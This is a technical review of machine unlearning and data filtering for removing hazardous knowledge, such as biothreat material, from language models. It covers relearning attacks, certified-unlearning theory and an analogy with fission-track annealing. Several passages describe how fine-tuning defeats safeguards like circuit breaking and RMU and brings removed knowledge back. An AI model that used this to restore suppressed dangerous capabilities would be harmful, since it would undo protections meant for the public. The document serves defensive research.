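Unlearning and safety fine-tuning both start from a model that already has the knowledge, and in most tests further training brings much of it back. Developers could instead keep the knowledge out from the beginning, or choose more carefully which parts of the network to change to remove it. Several groups report that such methods make models far more resistant to relearning.

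A model can resist relearning because it has little knowledge left to recover, or because something makes the subject harder to learn, whether or not any knowledge remains. A model that learns the subject faster than a reference model still has some of the capability, but if it learns more slowly, something is obstructing the learning.

### Leaving documents out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, leaving out documents related to biological threats. They used another language model to compile a list of key terms from papers on the subject, and their stricter filter dropped every document containing at least two of these terms. This removed about 8 per cent of the documents from the main training data and 9 per cent from the final stage. A milder version used a small classifier to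 keep harmless documents that the stricter filter would have dropped from the final stage. All the filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training.

They tested the models on WMDP's biology questions, some of which a model can answer without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent. They therefore dropped questions that three other models could guess from the options alone. In a second test, the models never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models scored no better than chance.

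The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the forbidden subject, over about 10,000 steps. They report that the filtered models withstood this, more than ten times the fine-tuning that the post-training safeguards they compared could withstand. This attack mainly measures how slowly a model that lacks the knowledge learns it.

Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles reveals more about leftover knowledge because the articles don't teach the subject. It did not change the filtered models' scores, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a finished model to scramble its activations on harmful text. Circuit breaking had evidently suppressed much of the knowledge without removing it.

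A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on a set of 1,000 questions, while models with circuit breaking did badly. Combining the two methods gave better protection than either alone, but no combination held up when the models were fine-tuned and then given questions with passages. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false documents about biology to the training data, and found no convincing benefit over filtering.

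### Leaving out parts of documents

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their compute budget limited them to models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, which know too little about weapons to measure. They filtered individual tokens because a document about farming, for example, may contain a paragraph about infections. Dropping the whole document would lose the text about farming, while keeping it would teach the model some medicine.

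One version, called loss masking, lets the model read the medical tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. The other, called removal, replaces them with a blank marker. After removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as models grew.

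The researchers then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion weights, a model treated with RMU needed about two thirds as many tokens as one trained on filtered documents, and a thirteenth as many as one trained with token removal, even though it started with a much higher loss. If the RMU model had first learned medicine, as in ordinary unlearning, its faster relearning suggests that it still had some of that knowledge.

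Filtered models could still recognise medical text. Probes separated medical from other tokens almost as well in these models as in unfiltered ones, so a probe that detects a topic does not show that a model knows much about it. After the same refusal training, the models trained with token removal refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford suggest that, to refuse, these models only had to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. The models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease.

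### Confining knowledge to weights that can go

Filters always miss some documents. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov and colleagues let the model learn the dangerous material but try to confine it to a group of weights that developers can later delete. Only those weights may change when the model trains on text labelled as dangerous. They hope the model will also use this group for dangerous text that nobody labelled.

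Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report in *DETER* that the method resists adversarial fine-tuning and can outperform filtering when the labels are imperfect. Deleting the weights should also delete the knowledge, so the method is meant to leave less behind rather than make later learning harder.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi's own method tries to make later learning harder. They trained models with 113 million to about 1 billion weights, again using medicine as the stand-in. A classifier ranked web documents by medical content, and the researchers left out the highest-ranked ones, which held 20 per cent of all tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps on the remaining documents, they took one gradient ascent step on the most medical of the excluded ones, to make the model less likely to produce that text.

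For comparison, they trained models with document filtering alone and with token filtering. They also applied RMU to the finished document-filtered models. The table shows how many millions of tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Weights | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
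|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

The researchers used weaker suppression and stronger token filtering at the largest size than in the other rows, so the trends with size are approximate. Suppression raised loss only slightly elsewhere. The largest model's loss on general text was 0.01 nats above the unfiltered model's. Its loss on the answers to biology questions was 0.59 nats above, compared with 0.44 for document filtering alone.

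None of these models had much chance to learn medicine during training. At the 20 per cent cut, the filter caught 99 per cent of the medical documents in a test sample, and the RMU model was first trained on the same filtered data. The table therefore measures how hard it is to teach the models medicine, not how much medical knowledge survived removal. RMU added a little difficulty, and suppression added much more. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether the methods also differ in how much knowledge remains.

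The suppressed model has no head start in learning medicine, but the suppression leaves a very strong trace that is easy to detect. Before fine-tuning, the model's loss on medical papers was 8.04 nats above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.21 for document filtering alone. On average, it assigned each token a probability about 2,500 times lower than the filtered model did.

The absolute amounts of fine-tuning are small. At about 41,000 tokens per step, the largest filtered model caught up in two or three steps. The suppressed model took about 51 steps, or 2.09 million tokens, which is 0.01 per cent of its pretraining data. These amounts look hard to reconcile with the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood.

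Much of the difference probably comes from what the two groups measured. O'Brien and colleagues tested answers to questions, whereas Glarou and Jaggi's target was how well a model predicted the text of medical papers. A model can improve at that by learning the papers' style and common vocabulary. Their filtered model with 521 million weights learned to predict the papers without getting any better at answering medical questions. Its loss on the answers was 1.37 nats above the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning, and 1.54 nats above when it reached the target for medical papers.

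The researchers continued fine-tuning the two largest sizes well beyond the target, up to about 16 million tokens. By the end, the suppressed models were still worse at medical questions than the document-filtered ones but about level with the token-filtered ones, so their large lead over token filtering in the table didn't last on these questions.

At 521 million weights, Glarou and Jaggi found that gradient ascent spread through pretraining raised the fine-tuning needed for relearning to 13.5 times that of filtering alone, but gradient ascent on the same documents after pretraining raised it to only 1.06 times. Starting 60 per cent of the way through pretraining raised the figure to 16, but did more harm to the model's knowledge of biology. Glarou and Jaggi suggest that a network early in training has not yet separated medicine from related subjects, so early suppression disrupts features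 that these subjects share, but they have not tested this explanation.

The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes, also mattered. It keeps running averages of past gradients, and the researchers kept separate ones for learning and suppression. When learning and suppression shared averages, medical loss was much higher at the end of pretraining, but nearly all of the extra loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

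### Editing details instead of shared features

Developers who already have a trained model need a removal method that works after training. Two 2026 studies attribute the weakness of ordinary unlearning to the directions in which it changes a network. A network's activations on any set of texts vary a lot along some directions and little along others, and principal component analysis ranks the directions by this variance.

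*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) found that the high-variance directions for WMDP's biology texts correspond to common words and broad terms such as "virus" and "outbreaks", which harmless biology also uses. Low-variance directions respond more to the details of particular facts. In Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary unlearning methods put 33 to 41 per cent of the weight change analysed into the top 50 directions. An attacker's fine-tuning put 34 per cent there, so it changed the weights largely along the same directions.

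Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, derive an approximate formula for the share of a change that relearning undoes:

$$R_k \approx 1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}.$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along direction $k$, $T$ is the number of relearning steps, and $c$ is a constant. When relearning has undone 90 per cent of the change along one direction, it has undone only about 2 per cent along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. The derivation treats the network as roughly linear and assumes the attacker's data resemble the forgotten data. In the team's measurements, relearning often undid more than 90 per cent of the change along the strongest directions and much less along weaker ones.

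RepSelect acts on the weight update. It first calculates the gradient that would make the forget set less likely, then finds that gradient's 512 strongest directions. Before the update, it shrinks the part of the activations $a$ that lies along each of them:

$$a' = a-\sum_{i=1}^{512}\left(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)\langle a,v_i\rangle\,v_i.$$

The $v_i$ are the directions, $\lambda_i$ their strengths, and $\lambda_{\min}$ the smallest strength. If a direction is ten times as strong as the weakest, the update keeps a tenth of its component along that direction. RepSelect does the same on the output side of the weights, leaving an update that contains mostly details specific to the forget set.

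Xiao and colleagues' method, minor component unlearning (MCU), changes the training objective instead. It subtracts the average activation direction and the strongest components before calculating the unlearning loss, so the loss depends mainly on what remains. They combined MCU with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which trains parts of the network so that their outputs on the forget set are unrelated to the original ones. They tested both combinations with and without CIR, an earlier filter that removes dominant directions from weight updates, much as RepSelect does.

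Both teams tested Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP biology. Like Deeb and Roger, they retrained the model on some of the facts and tested it on the others. The table shows percentages after this retraining, except for the 64.0 accuracy, which is for the original model without further training. Guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Method | Overlap with the words of the right answer (Sondej and colleagues) | Multiple-choice accuracy (Xiao and colleagues) |
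|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 28.3 | 64.0 |
| NPO | 25.2 | 66.7 |
| RMU | 27.9 | 49.8 |
| RepSelect | 16.9 | not tested |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | not tested | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | not tested | 26.4 |

The new methods did much better than NPO and RMU in both studies, but the two columns reflect different limits on damage to the model. Sondej and colleagues stopped each method once it had slightly changed the model's predictions on ordinary text, and by then NPO and RMU had made the model forget very little. Xiao and colleagues let the older methods do more damage. RMU, for example, cut accuracy on the general MMLU questions from 65.1 to 45.5 per cent, whereas the combination in the last row left it at 64.5.

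RepSelect's lead on biology comes mostly from removing more before relearning begins. At that point, the average per-token probability of the right answer was 16.0 per cent in the original model, 13.7 after NPO and 2.0 after RepSelect. Relearning raised these to 16.8, 14.8 and 3.8, but NPO had little effect for relearning to reverse. Even when the researchers relaxed the limit, every older method ended above 11 per cent after relearning.

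The difference in resistance is clearer for harmful answers about animal abuse. Some older methods suppressed these as strongly as RepSelect did, but relearning fully reversed their effect. With RepSelect, a reduction of about 13 per cent per token remained, which is modest but adds up over a long answer.

MCU alone contributes less than the table might suggest. Without CIR, it lowered accuracy on the biology questions after relearning by about one point, whether combined with RMU or MLP Breaking. Adding CIR alone to MLP Breaking lowered accuracy from 58.8 to 29.7 per cent. On the cyber questions, replacing MCU with sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a model so that small weight changes do not undo the unlearning, lowered accuracy from 31.6 to 28.5 per cent. A control experiment does support subtracting the strongest directions. Biology accuracy after relearning was 26.4 per cent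 when the researchers subtracted those and 29.7 per cent when they subtracted the same number of random directions.

Neither study includes a model that never learned the facts, so it is hard to tell whether unlearning removed the knowledge or only obstructed its recovery. Xiao and colleagues' formula predicts slow recovery, not permanent loss, because every change reverses if $T$ is large enough. But they also argue that weak directions carry details specific to each fact, which training on other facts cannot reconstruct. If unlearning destroyed those details, it removed the knowledge. If it only moved the weights along directions that the attacker's training hardly affects, another attack might still recover it.

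The results of the attacks tried so far suggest that the knowledge was removed. Rounding the weights of RepSelect's biology model to four bits, training it on unrelated text and training it on harmless biology each left the probability of the right answer at about 2 per cent. Training only along the weaker directions brought it to 2.7 per cent, less than ordinary relearning did. Xiao and colleagues gave their attacker the original model and trained the unlearned one to copy its activations on some of the forgotten facts. Accuracy on the remaining forgotten facts reached only 28.0 per cent.

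### Starting again with new weights

Distillation discards the old weights, so it avoids the question of which directions to edit. A developer removes the material from the original model by unlearning, then trains a new, randomly initialised network to copy that model's outputs. Siddiqui and colleagues found that unlearning was generally harder to reverse when the weights moved further, and the new network doesn't start from the old weights at all. It learns only from the unlearned model's outputs, but if those still contain some of the knowledge, it may learn that too. It may also copy any suspiciously low probabilities.

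*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* tested this as a removal method. According to Rathi and Radford, the resulting models could match one trained only on harmless data. This is strong evidence that the method leaves less behind, since there is no reason to expect the method to create a new obstacle to learning. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that the experiments covered only models of up to 500 million weights and attacks of up to 500 steps.

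Sondej and colleagues estimate that distillation takes roughly as much compute as pretraining. With that much compute, a developer could often filter the data and train again. Distillation is more attractive when nobody can identify all the documents to filter, or when the developer already planned to train a new model from the old one's outputs.

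## What theory can guarantee about removal

Tests of removal cover only the attacks someone has tried, while a mathematical proof could also cover attacks nobody has thought of yet. Such a proof has to be about the procedure that produced a model, because the finished weights don't reveal which data went into them. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) that different datasets can lead to the same weights.

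### Retraining one shard

Retraining from scratch achieves exact unlearning by construction, and Bourtoule and colleagues devised a way to get the same result with less computation. They split the data into shards, train a separate model on each shard with no information shared between models, and combine their outputs by vote.

Suppose a company has a million photographs in ten shards of 100,000, and someone asks it to delete a photograph in the fourth. The company discards the fourth model and trains a replacement from random weights on the other 99,999 photographs in that shard. The other nine models weren't trained on the photograph, so they stay as they are, and the replacement joins them in the vote. Training time is roughly proportional to the number of examples, so the request takes about a tenth as long as full retraining.

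The company can reduce retraining further by adding each shard's data in ten slices and storing the weights before each new slice. If the photograph is in the last slice, starting from the latest stored weights cuts the work by a factor of 5.5, but if it is in the first slice, the work stays the same. The average reduction over all ten positions is only about 30 per cent.

The advantage of sharding shrinks as requests accumulate. Thirty random requests affect 9.6 of the ten shards on average, so a company that handles them together must retrain almost everything. Sharding can also reduce accuracy, because each model learns from a fraction of the data. With 20 shards, accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points on photographs of house numbers. On ImageNet, a much harder collection, it fell by 19 points, and retraining for 39 requests was only 1.36 times faster.

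Researchers are still developing the scheme for image classifiers, as in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026). It suits language models poorly because each model would learn from only a fraction of the text. Dangerous knowledge spread over thousands of documents would also probably be in every shard, so removing it would mean retraining every model.

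### Statistical closeness to a retrained model

Approximate guarantees allow a small difference. Let $U$ be the unlearned model and $A$ the reference model, each the outcome of a random process. For every set $O$ of possible models, the guarantee requires

$$\Pr[U\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A\in O]+\delta,$$

and the same with $U$ and $A$ exchanged. In words, no outcome may be much more likely for one model than for the other. The parameter $\varepsilon$ limits the ratio of the two probabilities, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions.

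Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.00001, and an attacker's method extracts a certain phone number from 1 per cent of reference models. It can extract the number from at most about 2.7 per cent of unlearned models. The limit applies to anything an attacker computes from the weights, including the results of further training, so a guarantee with a small $\varepsilon$ would rule out the recoveries that relearning tests are designed to detect. At an $\varepsilon$ of 50, the permitted ratio between the two extraction rates is about $5\times10^{21}$, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

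A model can meet the guarantee and still be useless, because replacing all the weights with random numbers would fully satisfy it. Much of the research also compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same unlearning procedure, which may have damaged both equally.

A developer can obtain a guarantee in advance by training with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of each record. But this limit, $\varepsilon$, weakens as the number of records to be forgotten grows, so forgetting 100 records multiplies $\varepsilon$ by 100. Shankar and colleagues also write that developers cannot add differential privacy to a language model after deployment.

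### Noise in place of heat

Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Langevin Unlearning*, prove an approximate guarantee for a form of training that adds noise at every step. If $f$ is the loss and $x_k$ the weights after $k$ steps, then

$$x_{k+1}=\Pi\left(x_k-\eta\nabla f(x_k)+\sqrt{2\eta\sigma^2}\,W_k\right).$$

The gradient term moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss, with step size $\eta$. $W_k$ is random noise drawn anew at each step, and $\sigma$ sets its strength. The operation $\Pi$ returns the weights to a ball of fixed radius if they leave it.

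After enough steps, the weights follow a stable distribution that depends on the data but not on the starting point. To forget a record, the developer removes it and continues the same noisy training on the rest. The distribution then moves towards the one that retraining would have produced. If $\varepsilon_0$ is the initial distance between the two, the distance after $K$ steps is at most

$$\varepsilon_K\le\varepsilon_0\exp\left(-\frac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}R_k\right).$$

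The constant $\alpha$ is a parameter of the chosen distance measure, and $R_k$ is a positive rate. The distance can be converted into the $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above. For a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, the rate is constant and the bound falls by the same fraction at each step. Stronger noise reduces the initial distance by blurring the two distributions together.

Chien and colleagues tested the method on logistic regression, a simple classifier with a loss of this shape. Forgetting 100 images with an $\varepsilon$ of 1 took up to about 2,500 steps, while retraining took 10,000, and accuracy was similar.

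Physicists use the same kind of equation for a particle that slides down an energy landscape while surrounding molecules jostle it. When the steps are small, the stable distribution is proportional to $e^{-f(x)/\sigma^2}$. This is Boltzmann's law, with the loss as the energy and $\sigma^2$ as the temperature. If the landscape has several valleys, the weights must cross the ridges between them, and the typical wait grows exponentially with the height of the ridge divided by $\sigma^2$, as in the Arrhenius law for annealing.

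So does the guarantee for losses with many valleys, where the rate can be as low as a multiple of

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2(r+\eta M)^2}{\eta\sigma^2}\right).$$

Here $r$ is the radius of the ball and $M$ is the steepest slope allowed. The numerator is based on the worst landscape that could fit in the ball rather than on the real ridges. With a radius of 1, a step size of 0.01 and a $\sigma$ of 0.03, this factor is below $10^{-96{,}000}$, so the guarantee would take effect only after far more steps than anyone could run. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is too loose for practical use.

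The parallel with annealing is therefore exact in form for this one algorithm, but the two processes differ in other ways. Heat alone repairs a crystal because the ordered lattice has the lowest energy, whereas noise alone would scramble a network, and only the slope of the loss on the retained data moves the weights towards a retrained model. The method also assumes that the original training used the same noise, as if fission tracks had formed in a crystal already at the annealing temperature. A geologist can measure the length of a single track, but $\varepsilon$ describes a distribution of models and can't be measured from one of them. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU add no such noise, so this parallel gives no reason to expect them to behave like heat.

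### Why large language models fall outside the proofs

Besides matching noise, the proof requires a smooth loss and original training that has reached its stable distribution. Developers normally train language models without the injected noise, use a loss with many valleys, and stop long before training reaches a stable distribution. *SoK* (2026), a review, names the many valleys as a key barrier to certified unlearning. *WARP* (2025) applies noisy unlearning to deep image classifiers but treats the resulting $\varepsilon$ only as a noise level, because none of the formal conditions hold for these classifiers. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) states that it is still unclear whether its assumptions hold for transformers, the type of network used in most language models.

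In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) avoid assumptions about the loss and the original training. They shrink the original weights to fit inside a ball, then fine-tune on the retain set with added noise and a cap on the size of each gradient. The ball limits the distance between any two starting points, and the cap limits how much each step can increase it. Enough noise hides the resulting difference.

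The tests used networks with about 4,000 and 20,000 weights and aimed to remove the influence of a tenth of the training images. In one run with the larger network, 30 noisy steps reduced accuracy to almost zero, but ordinary fine-tuning then quickly restored it. The method reached 50 per cent accuracy after 23 passes through the data, compared with 30 for retraining.

Larger networks tolerate the noise less well. In that run, the noise added at each step was about 1.8 times as long as the ball's radius. This ratio grows with the square root of the number of weights, so with the same settings it would be about 1,100 for a model with eight billion weights.

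Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, saw this problem in a small vision transformer, whose accuracy fell from 88 to below 20 per cent and did not recover. They also argue that a method whose guarantee covers every starting point cannot be both highly accurate and much faster than retraining. If noisy fine-tuning could turn a trained model into a good unlearned one in a few steps, the guarantee would imply that it could do the same from random weights, so training from scratch would be just as quick. By this reasoning, starting from random weights should also give the head start that Koloskova and colleagues measured, so the head start may depend little on what the original model had learned.

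Dolgova and Stich get better results by adding noise to one block of weights at a time and by assuming that the original and retrained models are close together. After forgetting one class of CIFAR-10 images, their model was 83 per cent accurate on new images, compared with 86 per cent for a retrained one. But the guarantee now depends on an estimate of that closeness, which they made from ten pairs of training runs. A developer who cannot afford to retrain a large language model even once cannot make such an estimate. *Unlearning in LLMs* concludes that no existing method gives practical guarantees at that scale.

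### Altered images that a model still recognises

Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, argue that even a guarantee of statistical closeness can leave something behind. An unlearned classifier may recognise a slightly altered version of a forgotten image when a retrained one does not. For an image $x$ of class $y$, they define residual knowledge as

$$r_\tau(x,y)=\frac{\Pr[m(x')=y]}{\Pr[a(x')=y]},$$

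where $m$ is the unlearned model, $a$ the retrained one, and $x'$ a random alteration of $x$ of size at most $\tau$. If the unlearned model recognises 90 of 100 altered copies and the retrained model 60, the ratio is 1.5. Values above 1 suggest that the unlearned model has kept some information about the image.

Their argument that such differences are inevitable uses the geometry of high dimensions. Treat each image as a point on a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, and suppose that the two models disagree on at least half of the sphere. The share of the sphere that lies further than $\tau$ from the region of disagreement is then at most

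$$\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(d-1)\tau^2/2}.$$

A small colour image has 3,072 numbers. At $\tau = 0.1$, the share is about one in seven million, so almost every image has a close neighbour on which the models disagree.

The geometry is sound, but the theorem built on it is much weaker than "inevitable" suggests. The theorem multiplies the result by $2\delta/(1-e^{-\varepsilon})$, which is about 3 in 100,000 when $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\delta$ is 0.00001. The proof also treats this figure as the actual rate at which the models' probabilities differ strongly, but the guarantee makes it only an upper limit. Even two models retrained on the same data would disagree about some images, and Hsu and colleagues did not measure how often.

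A valid guarantee covers every outcome, including whether the model recognises a randomly altered image. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the unlearned model may recognise such images up to about 2.7 times as often as the reference, averaged over many training runs. A ratio of 1.5 would be within the guarantee, which is a reason to ask for a smaller $\varepsilon$.

In their main experiment, classifiers had to forget 2,000 aeroplane photographs, half of those in the training data. The table shows the percentage of these photographs that each model recognised after the researchers added random noise to them. Noise levels are for pixel values between 0 and 1. RURK is the remedy the researchers propose.

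| Noise level | Original | Retrained | Noisy gradient descent | RURK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 86 | 89 |
| 0.013 | 99 | 85 | 50 | 77 |
| 0.031 | 83 | 73 | 9 | 38 |

After noisy gradient descent, 8.5 per cent of the photographs had a ratio above 1 at the middle noise level. But the model recognised far fewer altered photographs overall than the retrained model, so these high ratios may reflect ordinary disagreement between models. The experiment doesn't test a real guarantee, because the researchers trained the original model without the required noise.

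A smaller experiment with 100 forgotten images gives a clearer sign of residual knowledge. After unlearning with a method based on a linear approximation of the network, the model recognised 79 per cent of the images at the highest noise level, compared with 69 per cent for the retrained model. However, both models started from a network trained on the whole of CIFAR-10, which apparently included the forgotten images, so the retrained model was not a clean reference.

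RURK fine-tunes the model to keep its loss low on the retain set while raising it on the images to be forgotten and on noisy copies of them. On CIFAR-10, it came closest to the retrained model across four standard measures, but its average gap of 2.65 points was only slightly smaller than the 2.71 of a similar method without the noisy copies. On a larger dataset with 100 classes, RURK's gap was 5.3 points, compared with 6.3 for the original model before unlearning.

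At the highest noise level, the remedy also overcorrected. The RURK model recognised about half as many photographs as the retrained one. It had not relearned the forgotten photographs after 30 passes through them, whereas the retrained model learned them in about 17. Hsu and colleagues consider a ratio below 1 tolerable, but such slow relearning is itself a trace of the unlearning.

### What the retained data can still teach

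Exact and approximate guarantees both use a model trained on the retained data as their standard, so they allow an unlearned model to keep any knowledge that such a model could acquire. In one experiment, a model retrained without some of the aeroplane examples still recognised 90 per cent of them because it had learned from the remaining aeroplanes. When the researchers removed the whole class, the retrained model recognised none.

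Retraining therefore meets Deeb and Roger's condition, that the weights carry no information about an answer, only if the retained data carry none. This is plausible for a random birthday, but less so for a method that follows from general principles, like the algorithms that Zhao and colleagues' models rederived. A developer could delete every document about a weapon, retrain from scratch and satisfy the definition with $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both zero, but the model might still be able to infer how to make the weapon from ordinary chemistry and biology.

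## Where the comparison with fission tracks holds and fails

Any two things are alike in some ways, so a list of similarities between crystals and neural networks would prove little. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) describes a stricter way to judge scientific analogies, which the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed in 1966. Her method starts by listing the features of the familiar system in one column and those of the less familiar system in another. Pairs that match form the positive analogy, known differences form the negative analogy, and points nobody has checked form the neutral analogy.

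Hesse also required that the two systems share observable features, that those features be causally connected to the conclusion, and that the systems have no essential difference. For example, physicists once modelled heat as a fluid, but by Hesse's standard that analogy failed when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to fluid flow.

The Encyclopedia objects that what counts as essential depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. Here, the comparison with fission tracks could support the conclusion that researchers can detect unlearning or the conclusion that someone can recover the unlearned knowledge. Heat shortens the tracks in a crystal, and geologists infer the heating from the tracks' length. This supports the conclusion about detection, but it gives no reason to expect recovery, because nothing in the process restores a shortened track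 to its original length.

| Fission tracks | Nearest counterpart in models | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| New track | A fact as the original model holds it | New tracks are nearly equal in length; facts differ in strength |
| Reduced length | A score between the reference model (0) and the original model (1) | Different tests give different scores |
| Time spent hot | Number of unlearning steps | The effect of a step depends on the method |
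| Temperature | None | Random noise mixed into the weights comes closest |
| Activation energy | None | |
| Chlorine content | How often a fact appeared in training | Frequency may also change a fact's initial strength |
| Partial annealing zone | Unlearning strengths that allow partial recovery | The best evidence comes from added noise |
| Complete erasure | Relearning no faster than in the reference model | Relearning can also become slower than that |
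| Etching threshold | The weakest trace a test can detect | |
| Steady formation of new tracks | None | A finished model learns nothing until someone trains it |
| None | Return of forgotten knowledge | |
| None | An answer less likely than in the reference model | |

### What crystals and models have in common

Erasure comes in degrees in both systems. The best evidence for models is an experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* with a method called UNDO. The researchers trained language models with 100 million weights on English and Korean, then made them unlearn Korean. They damaged the resulting weights $\theta$ by mixing in random numbers $N$:

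$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta+\alpha\beta N.$$

The damage increases with $\alpha$, from none at 0 to complete replacement of the weights at 1, and $\beta$ scales the random numbers. The researchers then repaired each network by training it to copy the unlearned model's outputs, usually until it had regained 95 per cent of that model's performance on English. The higher $\alpha$ had been, the better the repaired model resisted relearning Korean. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 made a noticeable difference, but $\alpha$ had to reach about 0.55 when the skill to forget was multiplication and division. This method is the closest equivalent to heating tracks in a furnace, because the noise acts on every weight, as heat acts on every track.

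Image classifiers also show partial recovery. *FG-OrIU* (2026) reports that training a new final layer after earlier unlearning methods restored performance on forgotten classes to between 15 and 70 per cent of its original level. Some of this recovery is probably new learning, since Gao and colleagues found that a new final layer can often recognise classes that the rest of the network never saw.

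In both systems, a test can also miss what remains. Acid may not reveal a strongly heated track even though some damage survives. In one of Xu and colleagues' runs, rounding, jailbreaks and worked examples restored none of the lost accuracy, but relearning on the forget set raised it from zero to 78.2 per cent, just below the original 78.9. Etching and relearning both alter the thing being tested, but only the model can be copied first.

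Measuring partial erasure requires a scale with two fixed points. For a track, these are the length of a new track and zero. For models, Song and colleagues put the reference model at 0 and the original at 1 for their lens scores, and Kaleem does the same for several tests. With a linear probe about three quarters of the way through Qwen3-0.6B, the NPO models scored 0.01 to 0.11 and the RMU model scored 0.00, which would mean almost nothing remained. With relearning, the same NPO models scored 0.70 to 0.84 and the RMU model scored 3.2. That last score cannot mean that RMU left three times the original knowledge. The original and reference models barely differed on the relearning test, presumably because the original could already answer the questions and had little to gain, so the two fixed points were too close together for a reliable scale.

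Whether knowledge counts as erased can depend on the test. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) classes knowledge as erased if no prompt or trigger brings it back. By that standard, RMU and NPO erase knowledge, although the paper acknowledges that light fine-tuning can restore some of it.

Geologists use several measurements as well, but they can convert between some of them. *Low-T Thermo* (2017), which presents a program for modelling thermal histories, converts the reduced length $r$ of tracks in zircon into their density relative to an unheated crystal:

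$$\rho=1.25\,(r-0.2),\qquad r\ge 0.36.$$

A reduced track length of 0.6 corresponds to half the original track density. No formula converts a probe score into a relearning speed. The nearest equivalent is the rank correlation Song and colleagues found between lens scores and later recovery, which even at its highest, +0.71, is too weak for a conversion.

Some facts are harder to unlearn than others, just as some apatites are more resistant to heat. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small language models on invented biographies, repeating some ten times as often as others. Before unlearning, the models scored about 80 per cent on new questions about either group. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the smallest model scored below 20 per cent on both, but it still scored about 20 points higher at completing the frequent biographies than the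 rare ones. Rare facts were also easier to remove from OLMo-7B, a larger model whose training data are public. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports that, in models that handle both images and text, knowledge from a final round of fine-tuning collapses much faster than knowledge from the main training.

How often a fact appeared in training may thus have an effect like that of chlorine in apatite. But a geologist can measure the chlorine in any grain, whereas outsiders can count a fact's appearances only if the developer has published the training data.

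### Differences that limit the comparison

Unlike shortened tracks, which never grow back, unlearned knowledge can return. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, unlearning moved the activations on the forget set an average distance of 31.7 along their main directions. After relearning, they were 1.0 from where they had started. This difference is essential, in Hesse's sense, to the claim that someone can recover unlearned knowledge.

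Geologists can use tracks to recover a rock's thermal history, but that is information about the heat. The counterpart in a model is information about the unlearning, such as which method a developer used. An attacker wants to know the removed facts themselves, which can differ even when their probe scores are the same. A track has no such further content to restore, and two tracks of the same length and direction are interchangeable.

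Unlearning also targets particular facts, whereas heat acts on every track in a crystal. Testers can therefore compare forgotten facts with retained ones in the same model. Because unlearning is targeted, it can also overshoot. A track's length cannot fall below zero, but an unlearned model may give the right answer a lower probability than a model that never learned it would, which puts the unlearned model below zero on Kaleem's scale.

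Geologists can calculate reduced lengths because new tracks are all almost the same length. In a standard zircon, unheated natural tracks average 10.89 micrometres and tracks made in a reactor average 10.94, a ratio of 0.995. Facts have no common initial strength. In Krishnan and colleagues' experiment, accuracy before unlearning was about the same for frequent and rare biographies, yet the frequent ones were harder to remove. A tester would need to measure each fact's initial strength separately, and accuracy is too crude a measure for that.

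The most serious gap in the table is the missing counterpart to temperature. The learning rate is an obvious candidate, since raising it makes each unlearning step larger. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) found that higher learning rates led models to give fewer forgotten answers, even when earlier turns of the conversation might have prompted them. But the paper attributes much of this to rigidity (the models responded less to the conversation) rather than to deeper removal.

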